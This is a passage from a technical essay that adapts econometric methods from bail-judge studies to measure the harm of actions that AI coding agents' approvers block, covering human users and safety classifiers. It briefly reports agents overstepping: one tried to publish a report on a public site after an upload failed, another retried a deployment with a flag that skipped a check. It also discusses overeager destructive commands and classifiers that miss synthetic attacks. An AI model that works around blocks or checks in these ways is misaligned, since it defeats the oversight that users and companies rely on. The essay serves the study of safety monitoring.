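Most researchers have no panels, so they look for indirect signs of defiers. They often check whether judges who are strict in one type of case are also strict in others. Frandsen and colleagues instead test monotonicity and the exclusion restriction together. If two judges release the same share of defendants and monotonicity holds, they must release the same defendants, so the average outcomes of the defendants assigned to each judge should match. More generally, average outcomes shouldn't change faster with leniency than the largest possible treatment effect allows.

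Sigstad checked how well such tests work by running them without using the fact that the judges had voted on the same cases. Most of the tests failed to reject monotonicity, although violations were common. One version of the Frandsen test did reject it in the data from both São Paulo and the US Supreme Court, but that version can also reject when monotonicity holds. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that monotonicity holds.

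The test by Coulibaly and colleagues is "sharp", meaning that it uses every restriction the assumptions place on the data. For agents, the restrictions are that as leniency rises, neither the share of all actions that run and cause harm nor the share that run harmlessly can fall. Suppose approver E allows 95% of actions, with 40 harms per 10,000 actions, and another approver allows 96%, with 30 harms per 10,000. More actions ran and fewer caused harm, so if chance can't explain the drop, at least one assumption is false.

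Coulibaly and colleagues applied their test to 331,971 Philadelphia bail cases decided by eight magistrates. The data come from a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson on how detention affects convictions. The test rejected the assumptions for robbery (p = 0.033), drug sales (p = 0.005) and drug possession (p < 0.001), but not for aggravated assault (p = 0.913) or for all cases combined (p = 0.821). The Frandsen tests rejected nothing at the 5% level.

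We can't tell from a rejection whether defiers or a failure of the exclusion restriction caused it, since magistrates can affect defendants in ways other than detaining them. But the pooled result shows that violations within subgroups can easily go undetected in a large data set, so a company should test deletions, uploads and permission changes separately.

A simpler check uses the method for finding what kinds of actions are marginal. Suppose A allows 500 uploads and B, who is more lenient overall, allows only 430. Uploads would then make up (430 − 500) / 700, or −10%, of the 700 marginal actions, which is impossible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend this check but warn that impossible shares appear only when violations are severe. They found no impossible shares in their patent data.

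### One thousand planted commands

For agents, the best public evidence on defiers comes from Anthropic's planted-command study, because it has two verdicts on every command. The 1,053 testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The study changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving a planted command did no damage.

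Anthropic reports overall block rates of 13.6% for the testers and 89% for auto mode's classifier. It also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these commands, the testers are the lenient approver and the classifier is the strict one. The 800 commands that only the classifier blocked are marginal, and the six that only a tester blocked are defiers. The difference in leniency is 910 − 116, or 794 commands, so the weights are

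- marginal commands: 800 / 794 = 1.008
- defiers: −6 / 794 = −0.008.

Only six of the 806 disagreements went against the overall order of strictness, a far smaller share than between Coelho and Castro. Even if every marginal command were harmful and every defier harmless, the error would be less than 0.8 percentage points. Here it would be close to zero, because all the commands were dangerous and the two groups should have nearly the same harm rate.

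The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% to 5% over a long session, while the classifier's stayed flat. If fatigue only makes people read fewer prompts, a tired user should be at least as likely as a fresh one to approve each kind of action. Stochastic monotonicity would then hold between the start and end of a session. It would fail if tired users also began rejecting long commands to avoid reading them.

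### Why ordinary actions may be different

The study can't establish whether monotonicity holds in normal use, because every planted command was dangerous. It shows that the classifier is stricter than people on clearly dangerous commands, but not whether it is stricter on the routine commands that make up most of an agent's work.

Other figures suggest the opposite for routine commands. Users reject about 3% of permission prompts, while the classifier blocked only 0.4% of benign actions in Anthropic's March tests, which used 10,000 real tool calls by employees. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of prompts, which aren't a random sample of tool calls. Some of the rejected actions were also probably dangerous, and employees may work differently from customers. Still, people may well be stricter than the classifier on ordinary actions and laxer on dangerous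 ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 actions include 100 that would cause harm, and that we apply the published rates to both groups as if they were comparable.

| | Users | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 14 | 89 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 2,997 | 400 |
| Share of all actions allowed | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Harms from allowed actions | 86 | 11 |

The classifier is now the more lenient approver, since it allows 2,522 more actions, but it lets through 75 fewer harms. The estimated harm rate of marginal actions is −75 / 2,522, or −3.0%.

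An analyst can tell that an impossible estimate is wrong, but a less extreme error can produce a plausible one. Suppose 100 of the 2,997 rejected actions that looked harmless were actually harmful, for reasons that only the users knew, and the classifier would have allowed all 100. The classifier would then let through 25 more harmful actions than the users, giving an estimated harm rate of 1.0%, which looks reasonable. If users and the classifier block different ordinary actions, the true harm rate among the actions that only the classifier allows would be about 3.4%.

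Users probably do have such knowledge. In the March tests, the classifier missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The user knows what they meant, so in such cases even a lenient user might block an action that a strict classifier allows.

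Employees had denied some of the 52 actions, so a few of the nine may be this kind of disagreement. But we can't tell from them how common it is, because the sample contains only actions that someone had already objected to, and it is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

### Asking several approvers about the same action

Unlike courts, agent companies can get several verdicts on any logged action. A company can send a stored command to five classifiers without running it again, and a person can judge it from the text of the prompt, as the testers did. The company can therefore count defiers in its own traffic instead of inferring their number from totals.

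It can even work out how harmful they are when only one approver is available for replay. Return to the example with 100 defiers, and suppose approver A is a classifier and approver B is a person. The company runs A on B's log and finds the following:

- B blocked 300 actions, of which A would have allowed 100. These are the defiers.
- B allowed 800 actions that A would have blocked, and they caused 55 harms. The marginal harm rate is therefore 6.9%.
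- B's other five harms came from actions that both would allow.

A's log contains 25 harms. If random assignment made the two logs comparable, about five of them came from actions that both approvers would allow, and the other 20 came from defiers. The defiers' harm rate is about 20%, which explains why the simple ratio gave 5% instead of 6.9%. With real data, these numbers would vary by chance.

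If the classifier's answers vary, each action should go through it several times, since an occasional reversal may only be noise. Approvers should also not see each other's verdicts. In São Paulo, judges' first votes imply that two judges would disagree in at least 7% of cases, but Sigstad found that pairs voting on the same panel disagreed in only 0.6%. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a command may defer in the same way.

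People are harder to study because they may judge a replayed command differently when they know it won't run. They may also have forgotten, or never have known, what the user wanted. Asking the original user within minutes would help, though too many extra prompts would add to the fatigue.

A rough disagreement rate is still useful when nobody can replay every decision. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) uses Sigstad's São Paulo data to set an upper limit on how often bail judges in New York might disagree. Such a limit narrows the range of possible effects of making strict judges more lenient. Monotonicity alone doesn't narrow that range when the outcome can occur only if the decision-maker permits it, as with pretrial misconduct or harm from an agent's action.

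### Changing a threshold or changing the approver

In the randomized threshold test, every action that runs with a threshold of 60 would also run with 80, because the score stays the same and only the cutoff moves. This is the clearest case of Vytlacil's common ranking, and it holds even if the scores are poor. Both thresholds must apply to the same score, because if the classifier produces a new one each time, some actions that run at 60 will by chance be blocked at 80.

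Anthropic's two-stage classifier allows a similar comparison, though it has no adjustable score. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions and missed 17% of overeager ones. Because the second stage re-examines only what the filter flags, the full classifier cannot block an action that the filter alone would allow. Comparing the two therefore satisfies monotonicity, provided both use the same first-stage answer. Running the second stage alone on every action would not guarantee this, because it has different final instructions and might block an action the filter allowed.

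Adding an item to a fixed list of forbidden commands is also safe, since it can only create new blocks. Adding the same item to a language model's prompt may not be, because it could change how the model applies the other rules. A team that adds its cloud storage to auto mode's trusted list and forbids changes to production has become more lenient on uploads and stricter on deployments. Comparing it with a team on the default settings would produce defiers, because each team's settings block some actions that the other's allow.

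Changing the classifier's input can also change how it ranks actions. Anthropic tried giving it only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. It was stricter overall, partly because it had no way to distinguish requested deletions from unrequested ones.

An upgrade to a classifier can combine all these changes, and in one published test the upgraded version missed some attacks that the old one had caught. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the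 old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The 2% matters because it applies to the attacks the old version caught, a much larger group than those it missed. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the old version missed 12%. If that rate also held for the separate set, then out of 1,000 attacks the new version would catch 60 of the 120 that the old version missed and miss about 18 of the 880 that it caught. The defiers' weight would be −18 / 42, or −0.43, which is more than 50 times as large as in the planted-command study. Some of the 18 may be chance reversals that would also appear if the old version judged the same attacks twice. A company comparing two versions should therefore rerun both on a sample of logged actions before it trusts the ratio, and should avoid changing the threshold in the same release.

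## Do approvers affect outcomes other than by allowing or blocking?

Even without defiers, the two-approver estimate is right only if an approver affects the outcome solely by allowing or blocking the action, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Bail judges probably come close to satisfying it, but agent approvers often don't, because they give reasons, differ in how long they take to answer, and may rule on the same agent's work dozens of times in one session.

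### Bail, patents and disability claims

A bail hearing in New York City usually takes place over a video link and lasts a few minutes, and other judges handle the trial and sentencing. Arnold and colleagues consider the exclusion restriction reasonable there because the judge makes a single decision and the outcome, misconduct before trial, follows fairly soon. They also cite two studies of similar settings in which the amount of money bail had no separate effect on defendants, but they still call the assumption "fundamentally untestable".

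Patent examiners also make a narrow decision, but they differ in how long they take to make it. A slow review leaves a startup uncertain about its rights and shortens its protection, because a US patent normally expires 20 years after the application. *What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020) found that startups assigned to lenient examiners had 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth five years later. If lenient examiners were also faster, some of that growth could have come from speed, so the paper analyzed review speed as a second treatment alongside the patent.

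Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point to a 2015 study of disability insurance that took a related approach. Applicants who work too much while waiting for a decision can lose their claim, so a slow examiner may keep them out of work long enough to make returning harder, whether or not the claim is approved.

### Two conditions

Let Y(z, d) be the harm that follows when approver z handles an action and makes decision d. The exclusion restriction consists of two equations:

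Y(A, 1) = Y(B, 1)

Y(A, 0) = Y(B, 0).

An allowed action must be equally harmful whoever allowed it, and a blocked action must have the same consequences whoever blocked it.

If the outcome is harm from the action itself, the equation for blocked actions always holds, because a blocked action causes no harm and both sides are zero. What the agent does after a denial therefore can't bias the estimated harm rate of marginal actions, as long as the analyst leaves later actions out of the calculation. If the outcome is all the harm in a session, both equations matter.

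| How the approver affects harm | Harm rate of the action itself | Net effect on session harm |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the action or changes the agent's instructions | Biased | Biased |
| Takes longer to answer | Biased | Biased |
| Blocks an action, and the agent tries another route | Unbiased if the analyst leaves out later actions | Includes the new route, but biased if the approvers' blocks lead to different routes |
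| Makes early decisions that change later actions | Biased after the first disagreement | Includes the later actions if each session has one approver |
| Leads users or agents to adapt to its strictness | Biased | Biased |
| Changes how much harm people notice and report | Biased | Biased |

### Approvals that change the action

Some approvers can change what they approve. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a user can edit a proposed plan in a text editor before the agent starts. If the log records this as a plain approval, the original plan will look as safe as the corrected one. The analyst should instead record a block of the original plan and an approval of a new one.

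A prompt for a shell command can also include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, which replaces the approver for the rest of the session.

Auto mode changes the agent's behavior before the classifier makes any decision, because it nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. In manual mode, an agent asked to clean up old branches might first ask which ones, and then propose a safer deletion. Researchers can therefore use the August change of default to estimate the overall effect of auto mode, but not the effect of the classifier's decisions alone.

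### Decisions that arrive late

A classifier usually returns a decision within seconds, while a person may take hours. If a colleague adds work to an old branch in the meantime, deleting the branch becomes harmful even though it was harmless when the agent proposed it.

In the earlier example, approvers A and B would both allow the same 9,000 of every 10,000 actions, and B would allow another 700. Suppose A is a person who often answers hours later, and the delay makes 18 of those 9,000 actions harmful. A's log then contains 43 harms instead of 25, and the estimated harm rate of marginal actions falls from 5% to (60 − 43) / 700, or 2.4%.

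The general formula shows why such a small difference matters. Let h(A) and h(B) be the harm rates of the shared actions under each approver. Then

error = (share both allow / share marginal) × [h(B) − h(A)].

Here the wait raises the harm rate of actions both approvers allow by only 0.2 percentage points, but the formula multiplies that increase by 9,000 / 700, or about 12.9. It also multiplies the effects of edits, warnings and anything else that changes the risk of those actions by the same factor.

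A delay can also cause a request to time out without an answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The action doesn't run in either case, but the agent may respond differently, so an analyst studying session harm should separate timeouts from denials.

### What agents do after a denial

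When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the denial's only explanation is the name of the rule the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". Codex's reviewer returns a rationale, and after a denial the agent must either switch to a "materially safer alternative" or stop and ask the user.

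Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In their illustrative snapshot, the agent continued on a safer path after four of seven denials and asked the user after the other three. They don't report how often the actions Codex took instead caused harm.

An agent may also replace a blocked action with a worse one. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. In another, a deployment failed a check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. Ordinary errors triggered both attempts, whereas denials come with an instruction against workarounds, so these cases don't show how often a denial leads an agent to try something worse.

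To see how replacements affect the calculation, suppose approvers A and B each handle 1,000 sessions in which the agent proposes deleting old branches. When blocked, the agent runs a safer command 80% of the time and otherwise stops to ask. Both approvers allow all the safer commands, which cause harm 2.5% of the time.

| | Approver A | Approver B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original deletions allowed | 600 | 900 | 300 |
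| Harms from original deletions | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Original deletions blocked | 400 | 100 | −300 |
| Safer commands run instead | 320 | 80 | −240 |
| Harms from safer commands | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| All harms | 20 | 44 | 24 |

The harm rate of the marginal deletions is 30 / 300, or 10%, and the replacements don't affect it. The net effect on session harm is 24 / 300, or 8%, because harm still occurs in 2% of sessions when a marginal deletion is blocked.

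An analyst who counts the original deletions and their replacements together gets neither number. B's sessions contain 980 executed commands and A's contain 920, so B appears to have allowed 60 more commands and caused 24 more harms, which is a harm rate of 40% for the extra commands. Calculating leniency and harm per proposed command instead gives 12%, which is also wrong. A's blocks led to 320 extra commands, so the two logs no longer contain similar actions.

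How much blocking helps depends heavily on how often the replacements cause harm. If they caused harm 12.5% of the time, each approver's sessions would contain 52 harms, so blocking would not reduce the total. This would be true even though the original deletions would still be harmful 10% of the time.

The session-level estimate also assumes that a block by A has the same effect as a block by B. Suppose A is a person who explains what the user wanted, which reduces the harms from A's replacements from eight to four. The estimated net effect rises to 28 / 300, or 9.3%, while the true effect of having A block a marginal deletion is 9%. The estimate is too high because A's explanations also prevent one harm among the 100 deletions that both approvers block.

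### Repeated blocks and overrides

Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, until the user approves a prompted action. A stricter classifier reaches these limits more often, so the user makes more of the later decisions in its sessions.

Non-interactive runs may have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic said Claude Code ends such a run when it reaches a limit. According to the company's more recent documentation, the action stays blocked but Claude keeps working. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews. A run that has ended can do no further harm, so the same three blocks can affect session harm differently depending on the product and version. A company should compare approvers within one version and one kind of run.

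Users can also reverse a block. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can approve one for the agent to retry. Codex lets the user approve a single retry of the exact denied action, although the reviewer can still refuse it. These overrides resemble successful disability appeals. The analyst should set D to 1 if the action eventually ran, and should not count the retry as a new action. If the retry runs much later, the delay may have changed the action's risk.

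### How one decision affects the next action

The basic calculation treats each action's harm if executed as fixed. In a session, it can depend on earlier decisions, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose an agent proposes copying a folder to outside storage and later proposes deleting the original. Approver A blocks the copy and approver B allows it, then both allow the deletion. The deletion destroys the only copy in A's session but does little damage in B's, so Y\* is 1 for A's deletion and 0 for B's, even though the commands are identical. An analyst who treats the deletion as a shared action will subtract the harm in A's session from the estimate for the marginal actions, making that estimate too low.

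Human decisions can also change what a classifier does later. If a user tells Claude not to push code, auto mode's classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can be lost when the software condenses a long session. An approval can make the classifier more permissive. Some of its misses in Anthropic's March tests came after the user had approved a similar action.

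Interference can extend beyond a session when agents share files or servers. If a lenient approver lets one agent delete a branch, another agent's session may fail even though a strict approver reviewed every action in it.

### How users and agents adapt

People may change their work or their settings when an approver blocks too much. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to full access or write overly broad rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with the word "python". OpenAI also warns, in a post about its code-review agent, that users will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard.

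If the log contains only reviewed actions, it omits harms from actions that bypass the strict approver. That approver then looks safer than it is, and the estimated harm rate of marginal actions is too high. The remedy, as with users' own allow rules, is to count the actions that skip review.

Blocks in Claude Code can also lead users to change its settings. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a dialog that appears after several blocks if the user hasn't yet described their trusted servers and services. The dialog offers to draft those settings from the project and recent sessions. A strict configuration may therefore become more lenient because of its own blocks, so a comparison over several weeks could find a smaller difference in leniency than one made on the first day.

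Agents can adapt immediately if they read the same rules as the approver. Claude and the classifier that reviews its actions both read a project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for the agent. Adding "never force push" makes Claude less likely to propose overwriting a branch's history and the classifier more likely to block it. Comparing projects with and without that line would mix the two effects, even if a company had chosen at random which projects got it.

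### Who notices the harm

The approver may affect whether anyone notices the damage from an agent's action, whereas courts record a missed hearing whichever judge released the defendant. A user who has just read a deletion command knows what to check if a file goes missing. If a classifier approves the same command, the user may discover the loss weeks later or never. But people may be reluctant to report harm from an action they approved themselves.

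Let r be the share of harms that someone records. If r is 60% for both approvers in the original example, the records include 15 of A's 25 harms and 36 of B's 60. The estimate is then 21 / 700, or 3%, which is 60% of the true 5%. Comparisons between kinds of actions would still be right if r were the same for each kind.

Unequal recording distorts the estimate more. If A is a person with an r of 80% and B is a classifier with an r of 50%, A's log contains 20 harms and B's contains 30. The estimate falls to 10 / 700, or 1.4%, and misses most of the marginal harm.

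Automatic records can have the same problem. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether such work exists and gives the result to auto mode's classifier. A company that used this information to identify harmful deletions would need to collect it in manual sessions too.

### Stopping at the first disagreement

If both approvers are classifiers, a company can run both on every action but let only the one assigned to the session decide whether to allow it. Until the classifiers disagree, the session has the same history it would have had under the other one, as long as both respond equally fast and send the same denial messages. At the first disagreement, the analyst can use B's sessions to count directly how often an action that A would have blocked causes harm, and ignore the rest of the session.

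This isn't possible with human approvers, because nobody knows what another approver would have decided. The analyst can instead use the first deletion or upload in each session. Using the first blocked action would be a mistake, because strict approvers block sooner and block different things, so the actions selected under strict and lenient approvers would no longer be comparable.

Either method discards most of the data, and the result may not apply to riskier actions later in a session. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a classifier denial. If two classifiers disagreed in as few sessions, about 90% of sessions would add nothing to the estimate.

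### Comparing whole sessions

If a company assigns whole sessions to approvers, the difference in total harm measures the full effect of replacing one approver with the other, including effects from reasons, delays and adaptation. This comparison doesn't require the exclusion restriction, because it doesn't involve dividing by the difference in leniency. In the deletion example, replacing A with B adds 24 harms per 1,000 sessions. A company needs that number to choose between them, but can't use it to determine how dangerous the blocked deletions were.

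The cost is precision, because each session counts as only one unit, or each project if several sessions share a code base.

### Testing for delay and adjusting for it

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest extending the balance test to review time, which for agents is how long each approver took to answer. If review times clearly differ, the approvers differ in more than their verdicts, but this doesn't prove that the delay caused harm.

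The same check works for the agent's proposals. If proposals differ between randomly assigned approvers before either has ruled on anything, users or agents are responding to the approver itself. Differences after the first block are normal, but they mean the analyst should not treat later actions as comparable.

If delay does differ, the analyst can treat it as a second treatment. Let w(j) be approver j's average wait in hours, and fit

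H(j) = a + βp(j) + γw(j),

where β is the harm rate of marginal actions and γ is the extra harm from an hour's wait. Separating the two effects takes at least three approvers whose waits don't simply follow their leniency. Suppose A waits three hours on average and lets through 43 harms per 10,000 actions, while approver G also allows 90% but answers at once and lets through 25. The 18 extra harms come from waiting, so γ is six harms per 10,000 actions per hour. If B also answers at once, comparing G with B gives the correct 5%.

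This calculation assumes that each hour of waiting does the same damage and that marginal actions have the same harm rate at every level of leniency. Neither assumption is likely to hold for agents. An hour's wait matters more during the working day, when colleagues are changing files, and the marginal harm rate may rise steeply among the most lenient approvers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a more flexible version that groups waits into categories, such as under and over two years for patents, but it requires estimating more effects. A company that controls the software could avoid the problem by delaying the faster approver's decisions to match the slower one's, but this would slow work down.

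### Judging harm without knowing the approver

To prevent differences in reporting, a grader who doesn't know which approver handled an action should judge whether it caused harm. The company would remove the approver's name, the permission mode and the verdict from the record, and show the grader the affected files or services before and after the action. It should select actions for grading by the same rule under both approvers rather than wait for complaints.

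Anthropic used a model to grade the flagged sessions instead of relying on users' reports, but doesn't say whether the model could identify which mode a session had used.

Hiding the approver from graders is hard when harm depends on what the user wanted, because a reply to a permission prompt shows that a person was approving. One grader could assess the damage from the files alone, while another reads only the user's original request. This would require saving the system's state before every action in the study and paying for people or models to inspect thousands of harmless actions.

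## What can be said about actions that every approver blocks?

Neither the marginal harm curve nor contraction covers the actions that every approver blocks, such as attempts to send secrets to outside services, and these may well be the most dangerous.

An analyst can still try to estimate μ, the share of all proposed actions that would cause harm if executed. Subtracting the share that an approver allowed and that caused harm gives the share that were harmful but blocked, including those that every approver blocks. Economists have estimated the equivalent of μ for bail courts by extending the trend across judges to the point where a judge would release everyone.

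### A judge who releases everyone

In their New York bail study, Arnold and colleagues set out to measure racial discrimination. Judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants, after adjustment for the court and time of the hearing. Some of that gap could reflect differences in misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest before trial. To separate discrimination from differences in misconduct, the researchers needed the average risk of misconduct in each group, including defendants who were kept in jail.

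The 268 judges released 73% of defendants across 595,186 cases, and about 30% of those released committed misconduct. If a judge released nearly everyone, her misconduct rate would be close to the average risk of all defendants, because assignment is as good as random and her defendants would resemble everyone else's. New York had no such "supremely lenient" judge, so Arnold and colleagues estimated what her misconduct rate would have been.

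For each judge and racial group, they plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the release rate. Defendants released by more lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates. The researchers then extended this trend to a release rate of 100% using a straight line through all the judges, a quadratic curve, and a local linear fit. They preferred the local linear fit, which gives the most weight to judges whose release rates are near 100%.

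| Method | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Implied risk among all jailed defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 57% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 52% |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 65% |

The last column combines these averages with the counts of released defendants that Arnold and colleagues give in an appendix. Under all three methods, jailed defendants appear much riskier than released ones, but the size of the gap varies. Estimates of the overall average risk range only from 36% to 39%, while estimates of the risk among jailed defendants range from 52% to 65%. Jailed defendants make up 27% of the total, so converting the average into a rate for them makes any error in it almost four times as large. For an approver that blocks 3% of actions, the error would become 33 times as large.

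The disagreement barely weakened the study's main conclusion. Discrimination accounted for 5.4 points of the 6.8-point gap under the first two methods and 4.2 points under the third. A safety team would need much more precision to know how dangerous blocked actions are.

### Checking the extrapolation

Arnold and colleagues tested their method on a quantity they could calculate for everyone. They used recorded characteristics, such as age and past arrests, to predict each defendant's chance of misconduct, and then hid the predictions for jailed defendants. Extrapolating from the released defendants came close to the true average of the predictions for both Black and white defendants. The local linear fit's 95% confidence interval included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly excluded it for white defendants.

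A company that scores every action with a separate classifier could run the same test. If extrapolating from the allowed actions gives the wrong average score for all actions, there is little reason to trust the method to estimate harm. Passing the test is weaker evidence in the method's favor, since approvers may also respond to things the score leaves out.

Another check in the appendix gives more reason for caution, because it shows that small changes in the points can move the ends of a flexible curve a lot. Judges' release rates are estimates, and chance makes some judges look more lenient than they are. When the researchers corrected for this, the straight-line estimates barely moved, but the quadratic estimate for white defendants rose from 31.9% to 36.8%.

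### Why approvers don't have to agree on a ranking

In the same data, a version of the Frandsen test rejected monotonicity for both racial groups. This would be a problem for comparing two judges, but not for extrapolating to full release. If every judge released everyone, any disagreement about whom to jail first would not affect who was released, so the judges' misconduct rates would be equal apart from chance.

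Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which carries over to agents. Suppose each approver ranks actions in its own way, from v = 0 for the least objectionable to v = 1 for the most, and allows those with v up to its leniency p. The chance that an action at position v is harmful is

μ + λ(v − ½),

where λ measures the approver's skill. An approver with λ = 0 ranks actions no better than chance. Averaging over the allowed actions gives their harm rate:

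harm rate among allowed actions = μ − ½λ(1 − p).

At p = 1 the last term disappears, so the result is μ whatever the approver's skill. If skill is unrelated to leniency, the average harm rates at each level of leniency lie on a straight line that ends at μ. If average skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, they lie on a quadratic curve that also ends at μ.

The method therefore replaces monotonicity with an assumption about the trend. In their 2020 slides, Arnold and colleagues say it requires "just good extrapolation", though that requirement can be hard to meet. The method still needs random assignment, and an allowed action must be equally harmful whoever allowed it.

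The trend can mislead when strict and lenient approvers differ in skill. Suppose 105 of every 10,000 actions would cause harm. A careful approver allows 90% of the actions, including 25 harmful ones, so the harm rate among allowed actions is 0.28%. A user who barely reads the prompts allows 97% of the actions, chosen more or less at random, so the harm rate is 1.05%, the same as among all actions. A straight line through the two rates reaches 1.38% at full approval, or 138 harms instead of 105. If the lenient approvers were the skilled ones, the estimate could easily be too low.

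The model's straight line also fits bail decisions better than agent actions. An action's chance of harm can't be negative, so λ can be at most 2μ, and the most objectionable action can be at most twice as dangerous as the average one. In bail, where the average risk is near 40%, the model allows some defendants to have a risk of almost 80%. If only 1% of agent actions are harmful, the model limits the risk for any group of actions to 2%, which is hard to believe for attempts to publish passwords.

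### Identification at infinity

The idea of learning about everyone from cases that are almost sure to be observed is older than the bail studies. Arnold and colleagues trace it to work on sample selection by Gary Chamberlain in 1986 and James Heckman in 1990, among others. Wages are a standard example because researchers observe them only for people with jobs, who may differ from everyone else in ways that affect pay. But some people have characteristics that make them almost certain to work, so hardly any wages are missing for that group.

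Economists call this approach identification at infinity. In many selection models, a score determines the chance of observing an outcome, and that chance approaches 100% only as the score becomes infinitely large. The idea is more concrete with judges because their release rates take the place of the score.

The closest predecessor of the New York method is work on hospitals by Peter Hull, one of the method's three authors. *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data* (Hull, 2018) used 30-day death rates to compare US hospitals, while allowing for the possibility that sicker patients go to particular hospitals for reasons missing from the records. Arnold and colleagues cite a 2020 version for its way of extrapolating without assuming a particular curve.

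Sessions without an approver could stand in for a supremely lenient judge if users didn't choose that mode themselves. A company could instead randomly assign sessions to run without an approver on a disposable copy of a project, with fake passwords and no connection to real services. Every action in those sessions would run, but someone would still have to decide what each one would have done in the real project. A copy also can't reproduce everything that makes an action harmful, such as a colleague who needed a deleted branch.

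### The last 1% of actions

In the two-approver example, A allows 90% of actions and lets through 25 harms per 10,000 actions, while B allows 97% and lets through 60. The 700 additional actions that B allows have a harm rate of 5%. If the 300 actions B blocks were equally dangerous, allowing them would add 15 harms, bringing the total at full approval to 75. Extrapolating the harm rate among allowed actions to full approval, as Arnold and colleagues do, gives almost the same total, 76.

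Approver F, from the contraction example, shows that both answers are too low. F allows 99% of actions and already lets through 90 harms, with 100 actions still blocked. Of the 200 actions between B and F, 15% are harmful, three times the rate between A and B.

Adding stricter approvers can make a straight-line estimate worse. Approver C allows 80% with 15 harms, and E allows 95% with 40. The line that best fits C, A, E and B reaches only 57 harms at full approval, fewer than B let through. Most of those approvers have approval rates far below 100%, and at those rates an extra percentage point of leniency adds few harms. A local linear fit would give them less weight.

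An analyst can also avoid extrapolating and calculate the lowest and highest possible values. If H is the share of all actions that the most lenient approver let through and that caused harm, and p is that approver's leniency, then

H ≤ μ ≤ H + (1 − p).

The lower limit applies if none of the approver's blocked actions would have caused harm, and the upper limit if all of them would have. For F, the limits are 90 and 190 harmful actions per 10,000. Because assignment was random, A's actions include about the same number of harmful ones. A let through 25 of them, so between 65 and 165 of A's 1,000 blocked actions would have caused harm. If B had been the most lenient approver, the range would have been 35 to 335.

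A lets through 25 of between 90 and 190 harmful actions, so it stops between 72% and 87% of them. Between 6.5% and 16.5% of its blocks are justified. These ranges hold even if A allows some actions that F blocks.

To get a single number, the analyst has to assume how many of F's 100 blocked actions were harmful. If they resemble the actions between B and F, 15 were harmful. The total is then 105, of which A blocked 80. A quadratic curve through A, B and F gives a total of 108, of which A blocked 83. The two answers are close because only 1% of the scale is left beyond F, and because both assume that danger keeps rising smoothly. If F's blocks are mostly attempts to send secrets to outside services, danger probably jumps in that last 1%, and the number of harmful actions A blocked could be much nearer 165.

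### Why 97% is still far from full approval

B approves 97% of actions, and its observed harms amount to 0.6% of all actions. The 3% it blocks could therefore contain five times as much harm as has been observed. This blocked share is small compared with that of courts, which release 73% of defendants, but it is large relative to the harm rate.

The appendix of the New York study applies the same kind of limits to judges who release 90% of defendants, which allows a direct comparison.

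| Most lenient decision-maker | Share blocked or jailed | Observed harm or misconduct, share of all cases | Possible average risk | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges at 90%, white defendants | 10% | 27.7% | 27.7–37.7% | 1.4 |
| Judges at 90%, Black defendants | 10% | 34.9% | 34.9–44.9% | 1.3 |
| Approver B (invented) | 3% | 0.6% | 0.6–3.6% | 6.0 |
| Approver F (invented) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9–1.9% | 2.1 |

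Average risk can be estimated more precisely, relative to its size, from judges who jail a tenth of defendants than from an approver who blocks one action in a hundred. Misconduct by defendants is common enough that the missing outcomes for the jailed tenth can't completely change the estimate.

Counting harmless actions, such as those that stay inside a sandbox, raises the approval rate, but we still know no more about what the blocked actions would have done.

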